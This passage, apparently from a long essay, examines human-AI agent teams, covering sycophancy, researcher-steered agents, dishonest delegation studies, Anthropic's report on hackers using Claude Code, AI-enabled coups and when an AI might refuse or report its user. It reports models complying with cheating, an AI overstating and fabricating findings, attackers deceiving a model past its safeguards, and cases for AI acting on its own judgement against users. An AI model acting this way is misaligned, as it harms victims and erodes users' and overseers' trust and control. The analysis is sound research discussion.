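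Li and colleagues therefore train the two skills separately. To teach the model how to ask, they measure how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed second model assigns to the correct answer. To teach it when to ask, they add a reward or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

Tests of longer tasks also need a user who can answer questions. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from complete tasks and gives the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user. It records how often the agent asks, how many questions it asks, and how much its performance improves per question. Gulati and colleagues write that the set has 285 incomplete task variants and that models' strategies on it varied widely, as they did in the team's own tests.

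*Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant details. It examines 700 incomplete software tasks to find which kinds of missing information affect success and whether users can answer questions about them. HiL-Bench, another test that Gulati and colleagues describe, penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

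These results apply mainly to badly stated aims. Like IDRBench, *LHAW* treats the original request as the right answer. If that request was to maximise orders, an agent that asked whether orders were the right target would learn nothing useful, and its improvement per question would fall.

Such a test also can't detect sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with the user against the evidence. An agent that accepted every opinion of the simulated user could get full marks. To measure sycophancy about objectives, researchers could give agents the firm's delivery records, which show the six-week backlog, and the manager's request to find new customers. In half the runs, the manager would add that she is sure demand is the problem. The share of runs in which the agent mentions the backlog would show how often it questions the objective, and the drop in that share when she sounds sure would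 show how often sycophancy keeps it from doing so.

Sycophancy matters most when the person wants the wrong thing, because then she needs an independent opinion. Suppose she is 60% sure that entering Germany is a good idea. If an agent endorses 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, its endorsement should raise her confidence to 87%. If a second agent endorses 95% of plans, good or bad, its endorsement should leave her at 60%. The two agents may write equally persuasive reports, so she can easily become 87% sure after an endorsement from the second agent, when she should still be only 60% sure.

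An AI agent can also change what the person wants. Neth mentions the worry that an AI that aims to satisfy preferences has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy, and notes that an off switch would not remove this problem. If developers reward an agent for the user's approval, the approval they measure can diverge from the user's interests, just as orders diverged from profit.

### How suggestions shaped a research programme

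A person corrects a mistaken objective by redirecting the agent, but redirection can also introduce one. In the architecture study, Safdar and Saadeldin recorded what the agent tried after each intervention. The agent tried roughly a hundred changes to an image classifier that had to work without the attention such models normally use, which compares parts of an image. The classifier had to compare channels instead, which are the different features the network computes across the image.

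Before the last phase, the researchers required bold structural ideas and gave the agent five example directions. They described these as a menu and told it to develop new ideas from the literature. The agent tried adaptations of all five, and each direction matches one of the first eight numbered hypotheses in the log.

| Example direction | Matching early hypothesis | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
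|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest links between channels | H3-1 | −0.17 |
| Simplify attention with a low-rank approximation | H3-4 | −0.27 |
| Combine local and global attention | H3-5 | −0.20 |
| Add a stage that compresses the image further | H3-6 | −0.06 |
| Use linear or state-space attention | H3-8 | −14.72 |

The agent discarded all five of these versions. It accepted only two changes in the whole phase, and both used another low-rank method, so even its successes came from one of the listed directions. Together they raised accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, from 77.65% to 77.91%. The next six hypotheses all failed, and five of them were narrow variations on the second success.

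Two of the directions, the strongest-links method and linear or state-space attention, were among several that the researchers had listed in the brief but the agent never took up on its own. It tended to stay close to its latest success and tried these two only after more explicit prompting, which suggests that the timing and force of a redirection matter as well as its content.

The study can't show how much the menu affected the work. It was a single run without a comparison, and the researchers changed the benchmark and added the demand for novelty at about the same time. Low-rank attention is also well known, so the agent might have found it without the menu. Safdar and Saadeldin treat the menu as an intervention that shaped the direction of the work.

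The researchers' rules also required the agent to keep or discard each change by comparing it with the current best design, so it could not develop two designs side by side or combine two ideas that had each failed alone. During the final run of failures, the agent wrote in its log that it should move to a fundamentally different family of methods, then proposed another small variation. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rules, though the agent also stayed cautious after bold changes failed, even when the rules allowed it to be bold. The workflow had no point at which the agent's log entry would prompt a person to reconsider the keep-or-discard rule.

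The manager risks mistaking her own suggestion for independent support. If she names three German competitors as examples, the agent may study those three and report that they are the ones that matter. If she mentions that demand looks strong, it may search for signs of demand. She could check by having a second agent do the same research without her examples and comparing the two reports before she decides.

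## When the person's objective is harmful

Unlike someone with a mistaken objective, who may welcome correction, a person with a harmful objective may know exactly what she is doing. Suppose the manager's bicycle lights have failed the German approval test and she decides to sell them in Germany as approved. She states her aim clearly, and she is right that it would make money. The agent asks which shops to approach first, she improves its plan, and a midpoint check catches a contradiction in the sales material. All of this makes the fraud more likely to succeed. The off-switch game offers no protection, because harm to cyclists counts in it only as far as she cares about them.

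### The argument and its premises

A centaur system makes its principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI acts) more likely to achieve their objective. Some principals have objectives that harm other people. If nothing else changes, a better system therefore leads to more harm from those principals.

The premise about success requires augmentation but not synergy. A fraudster gains from an AI if it helps her do better than she otherwise could, even if the AI would have done better alone. Experiments found augmentation on average but not for every task. For example, researchers who used ChatGPT to check published studies did no better than those without it. The gain also depends on what help the person could get without the AI, so a state that already employs skilled hackers probably gains less than a lone criminal who could not have hired any.

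Few people would dispute that some principals have harmful objectives, but their share matters. Suppose a system raises everyone's chance of success by the same amount. A share *b* of its users have harmful objectives, each of which does damage *D* if achieved, and the other users' objectives each bring a benefit *G*. The system does more harm than good if

*b* × *D* > (1 − *b*) × *G*.

If one user in a hundred has a harmful objective, the damage from a harmful success has to be more than 99 times the benefit of an ordinary one for the total harm to exceed the total benefit. Petty fraud would rarely reach that level, but an attack that killed thousands of people could. The formula also leaves out people who attempt something harmful only because the system has made it easier. So the argument shows that better systems help people with harmful objectives, but not that these systems do more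 harm than good overall.

*Criticism of the main framework in AI alignment*, a post written for an essay contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to research on keeping AI under human control. This research makes a disaster caused by uncontrolled AI less likely, but it also makes AI more useful to people who want to do harm. The author says how much this side effect matters depends on how likely one thinks disasters caused by uncontrolled AI and by misuse are, and that the side effect alone can't settle whether the research is good overall.

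### The bad principal problem

If the actor with which an AI is aligned wants to misuse it, better alignment helps that actor do harm. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the bad principal problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. They give the example of a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Alignment makes the AI more helpful to such a government. It also lowers the risk of accidents, which might otherwise have deterred the government from using the AI at all.

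Guest and colleagues define alignment as the extent to which an AI acts as its developer intended. By that definition, a ChatGPT user who asks for help with a crime doesn't create a bad principal problem. OpenAI doesn't want ChatGPT to help, so better alignment makes a refusal more likely. Better alignment would make help more likely if the AI's aim were instead to serve whoever is using it. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible. A tester who posed as an anti-AI radical reported that this early version suggested assassinating leaders in the field. OpenAI trained the model to be less harmful before releasing it.

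In a commercial centaur system, the manager is the principal within limits the developer sets. She can use the system to pursue a harmful objective only where those limits don't cover it or don't work. A developer with harmful aims faces no such limits unless a government imposes them.

Guest and colleagues suggest that governments license the development of powerful AI, refuse licences to actors who are likely to be malicious, and control access to the large computing clusters that development requires. They consider it more important to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can make a copy that serves their own aims. In 2023, removing most of a language model's safety features took only a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend better security at AI companies and possibly limits on publishing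 the weights of the most powerful models. Other remedies include criminal penalties for misuse and using AI to repair software weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

Several of these remedies depend on a government that is not itself the bad principal. The totalitarian government in the example would issue its own licences, so licensing would give its citizens little protection. Other countries could still restrict its supply of chips or keep it from stealing model weights.

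### Setting a goal without saying how

So far the principal's objective has been fixed, but the way people give instructions can also affect how much dishonesty they ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which participants could earn more by lying. Each participant privately saw the results of ten die rolls and reported them, earning one US cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six. Reporting a 6 every time would earn 60 cents, while honest reports would earn an average of 35 cents.

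In their first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each of the six outcomes, such as "if the die shows 1, report 1". Others picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine. The rest only set a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study of 801 people, participants in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The honesty rates among them were very similar.

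| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each outcome | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set only a goal | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. A person who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has told the machine to lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit gets much the same result without giving that instruction. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, because honesty also fell by 20 percentage points among people who had to spell out every rule, which the researchers had not expected.

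The goal condition did not exactly match the others. Only one of the seven settings on its dial was for maximum accuracy, so people had many ways to be slightly dishonest. However, the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported die rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Changing the labels at the two ends of the dial also made no important difference. The sums were tiny, so people may have felt that a lie did no harm. They might be more careful about a larger fraud, or more tempted by it.

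Setting only a goal is the closest of these conditions to giving an agent an objective and letting it find the method. A manager who tells her agent to get the lights into German shops by March, whatever it takes, doesn't have to mention the missing approval. But most people who use agents today write to them in ordinary language, and Köbis and colleagues found much less dishonesty when people did that. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. The writers classified 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, about the same share as when people wrote rules. Independent raters classified 40% that way.

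That study found no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from other people. A fourth study, on tax, found a small difference. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%. Most of the large drop in honesty in the earlier studies therefore seems to come from how people gave instructions, rather than from whether a machine received them.

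If so, decision points might make people more honest. When an agent shows its plan to report a 6 every time and waits for approval, the person can no longer use the excuse that they never asked for a lie. None of these experiments tested whether decision points have this effect. They also wouldn't help with people who approve automatically, and someone who prefers not to know could do that on purpose.

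### People and machines that receive dishonest instructions

Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, who earned more if they did what they were told. Both groups nearly always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time across the die-roll and tax studies, while the models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll study and 60% in the tax study. The difference remained when the researchers gave each group the instructions meant for the other.

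Machines can increase dishonesty even if nobody asks for more of it. In the die-roll study, the people who wrote instructions classified about 15 of every 100 as requests for full cheating. At their respective rates of compliance, machines would carry out about 14 of those 15 and humans would carry out 4 to 6. Machines may also lead people to delegate more often, which would increase the number of dishonest instructions.

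The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Misreporting a die roll for a few cents is also a minor wrong. The models complied less often in the tax study, where cheating took money from a charity, so their behaviour with dice is a poor guide to how they would respond to a request for help with a violent attack. The findings are more relevant to ordinary dishonesty at work, such as a false claim on a product page.

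### An espionage campaign as a centaur system

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports a more serious case, in which a group of hackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes, with high confidence, that it is sponsored by the Chinese state.

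Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort, making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying an organisation's systems to attacking them, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take and keep. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours, and a person then reviewed its work for five to twenty minutes.

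This fits the definition of a centaur system. The decision points came before risky or hard-to-reverse steps. A designer of legitimate agents would also put them there, but here they protected the attackers' interests.

The AI often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or by presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. More accurate reporting would help the bicycle-light firm, but it would also have helped the hackers.

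Other experts doubted how autonomous the campaign was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, calls the campaign "a hybrid model" in which people supervised critical decisions, and finds the 90% figure hard to accept. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, thinks many of the details are plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thinks the attacks themselves were trivial and the important development was that AI coordinated them.

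The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that some security professionals also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical evidence others would need to check its account. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that people who wanted regulation to serve their own interests were exploiting the incident. Anthropic does have an interest, since it sells AI for cyber defence and recommends that use in its report on the incident. It also sees only what people do with Claude, so its estimate of the AI's share of the work may be too high if the hackers did other work elsewhere.

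The campaign would still be a centaur system if people had done much more of the work. Nobody outside the group knows what it would have achieved without Claude, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. The case shows that such a team can pursue a harmful objective with some success, but not how much harm the AI added.

### When wrongdoing needs fewer people

Anthropic says that agents can now do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. Replacing a team with agents removes people who might have refused, resigned or told others about the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the need for many people's cooperation has always limited what leaders can do. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and employees report their companies' misconduct. In 1973, two senior American officials left office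 rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon.

If a scheme needs 20 people and each is 90% likely to go along with it, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI that always complies replaces all but two of them, the chance rises to 81%. In practice, leaders choose accomplices they expect to be loyal, and people tend to comply when those around them do, so the possibility of refusal is a weaker check than this calculation suggests. The human agents in the die-roll and tax studies also carried out a substantial minority of fully dishonest instructions for very little money.

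Twenty copies of one AI model will probably all make the same choice about whether to help with a harmful scheme, so they don't provide twenty independent chances of a refusal. If the model refuses, the scheme may lose its whole workforce at once. The way developers train that model therefore replaces many separate human decisions about whether to help.

Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with future AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, cyberattacks and weapons development. They describe three ways such AI could help a small group take over a country. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys him alone. The head of an AI company could have AI built with a hidden loyalty to him, which later versions would inherit. A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons. All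 three scenarios are hypothetical. They depend on AI advancing far beyond the systems of early 2025, and the first two also depend on governments or armies adopting it widely.

A commenter in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but if it didn't, the coup would be even more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect that a leader might succeed for a while using AI that was deceiving him.

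### Whether easier alignment makes misuse worse

If a controllable AI is more useful to people with harmful aims, perhaps we should be less eager to make AI controllable. Philosophers disagree about this in the case of language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to pursue goals written in ordinary language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, argue that such agents are safer than other designs because people can read their goals and predict their behavior in much the same way as they predict one another's.

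Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents are easier to align but concludes that they are likely to make the world less safe, because malicious people could also direct them more easily. He sees this as an instance of a broader conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. He lists good outcomes of well-aligned AI, such as better cancer detection, and bad ones, such as cyberattacks and surveillance, and judges that the bad outweigh the good. He also argues that the mistakes of misaligned AI are often harmless, as when a program comically mistranslates a name.

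Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that misuse is a serious danger and that there may be a trade-off. But he objects that Yum doesn't compare the outcomes with what would happen without alignment. Better computer vision will help with both cancer detection and surveillance whether or not anyone solves the alignment problem, and only the difference that alignment makes should count. He also objects that Yum's list leaves out the disaster that alignment is meant to prevent, in which people lose control of a powerful AI. A comical mistranslation by a simple program is weak evidence of what would happen if an advanced agent competently pursued an aim nobody intended.

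The dispute depends on whether better alignment reduces the risk from uncontrolled AI by more than it increases the risk from misuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI from 2% to 1% and raises the chance of an equally bad catastrophe from misuse from 1% to 1.5%. The total falls from 3% to 2.5%, so alignment is worthwhile. If it raised the chance of misuse to 3% instead, the total would be 4% and Yum would be right. Kirk-Giannini shows that Yum needs this comparison and hasn't made it. He doesn't make it either, so his reply defeats Yum's argument without proving the opposite conclusion.

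The definition of alignment that Guest and colleagues use removes part of the conflict. Aligning an AI with a responsible developer can reduce misuse by its customers. The conflict remains when a malicious person has the AI's weights, or runs the company or government that controls it. Making all agents harder to direct would be a poor remedy, because honest users would also find it harder to correct an agent's mistakes.

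### Refusal by the model

An AI can refuse a harmful request only if it can tell that it is harmful. The GTG-1002 operators lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and no single task revealed the whole purpose. An AI that judges each task separately therefore has the same weakness as an approval check on single actions. Most of the work in the manager's fraud would be ordinary too, including the list of shops and the photographs. Only the statement that the lights are approved is false, and the agent can't know that unless it has seen the test results.

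Stricter refusal also turns away honest users. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. It refuses 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, a ratio of more than ten harmless refusals to each harmful one. That ratio may be acceptable for requests about weapons but not for requests about tax forms. Developers therefore have reason to make models refuse more readily when helping with a harmful request would do great damage, even if most of the people turned away are innocent.

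### Limits set by developers

Developers can add explicit rules to a model's instructions. Köbis and colleagues tested a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting under any circumstances. They put each message either in the background instructions, which the developer controls, or at the end of the user's instructions. The prohibition at the end of the user's instructions worked best in both the die-roll and tax studies, but it usually didn't eliminate cheating. General rules in the background instructions worked less well, though they would be much easier to apply to every task. To use the most effective method widely, a developer would have to anticipate each kind of dishonesty.

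Köbis and colleagues recommend against product designs that let people set goals and claim not to know how the machine will pursue them. They also recommend always letting people do the task themselves. In the third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

A developer that monitors how customers use its model can detect patterns across many tasks. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign this way because the attack went on for so long. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations, but the hackers had already broken into some of their targets. A developer also can't monitor someone who runs a copy of a model on their own computers.

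### Approval by a second person

Requiring a second person's approval would restore some of the need for human cooperation that AI removes. The die-roll and tax studies suggest that this could help, since human agents refused 60% to 75% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. However, approving someone else's request may feel less serious than carrying it out, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

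The second person also has to be independent of the first. The human approvals in the GTG-1002 campaign didn't protect the victims, because everyone who gave approval worked for the attackers. In the bicycle-light firm, a salesperson whose bonus depends on the German launch would be a poor choice to approve the product page. A safety engineer who has the test results and doesn't report to the manager would be much better. Independent approval is too expensive to require for every step, so it makes most sense for a few serious ones, such as claims about safety or access to other people's systems.

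### Restricted access

Developers can also keep the weights private and let the public use a model only through their own service, which Guest and colleagues call structured access. The developer can then refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Users sometimes get around these controls, as the espionage campaign shows, but someone with the weights can remove many of them. However, structured access gives outsiders less freedom to study and adapt the model, and makes everyone more dependent on the developer.

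Restricting access to powerful AI also means trading off the dangers Guest and colleagues describe against those Davidson and colleagues describe. If fewer people have powerful AI, fewer potential criminals have it, but those who keep it gain more power over everyone else. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that limiting access to computing clusters may concentrate power. To limit this concentration, Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most capable AI with several independent organisations, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. These measures don't require releasing the weights to the general public. It is hard to decide how many organisations should have full access, because each additional one makes theft or misuse more likely but also makes it harder for any single one to dominate.

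### How far an AI should override its user

People who agree that an AI should refuse some requests can still disagree about how much it should rely on its own judgement. *Criticism of the main framework in AI alignment* favours the most independence, proposing AI that develops its own values by learning about the world and thinking critically, as people do. Such an AI would not simply obey someone with harmful aims, and it might notice injustices that most people overlook.

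One objection is that bad actors could look for independent AIs that share their aims, but the author thinks they would find it easier to use an obedient one. Another is that an independent AI could itself be malicious. The author replies that it would start with no power over people and, if it were no more capable than a person, would be about as dangerous as a malicious human. That reply is less convincing once AI is more capable than people or can make many copies of itself. The author also admits that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that thinks critically about its goals. The incidents of 2026, in which agents went beyond what anyone had authorised, are another reason to be wary of giving an AI more freedom to act on its own judgement.

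A completely obedient AI is only as good as its user. Requiring it to obey the law as well is an improvement but leaves difficult cases. Davidson and colleagues mention instructions that are legal but unethical, and a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what the law requires. An AI may also know less about a situation than a human official would and be easier to fool.

Declining to take part and acting against the user can call for different levels of suspicion. Suppose the agent suspects that the lights aren't approved. If the manager is honest, refusing to write the product page costs her €1,000. If she is committing fraud, it would do €50,000 of damage, but there is a 50% chance she would write the page herself, so refusing prevents €25,000 of damage on average. Refusing is better if the agent thinks fraud is more than about 4% likely. Suppose the agent could also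 report her to the German authorities, which would prevent the remaining €25,000 of expected damage but cost an honest firm €20,000. Reporting her is worthwhile only if fraud is more than about 44% likely.

The figures are invented, but a mistaken refusal will usually do less harm than a mistaken intervention, so an AI should need much stronger evidence to intervene. Before refusing or intervening, the agent could ask the manager for the approval certificate, which is a question about a fact rather than about what she wants. An honest manager could answer it in a minute. A dishonest one could forge the certificate, but that would be a more explicit fraud, and the die-roll results suggest that some people would not go that far.

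Any rule that lets an AI override its user also gives power to whoever writes the rule. If the developer decides which requests the agent refuses and when it reports people, a developer with harmful aims can use those rules against its customers. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share information about the rules their models follow and to let several independent groups test whether the models comply. The manager could then learn in advance what the agent would refuse, and outsiders could check that it was not also serving someone else.
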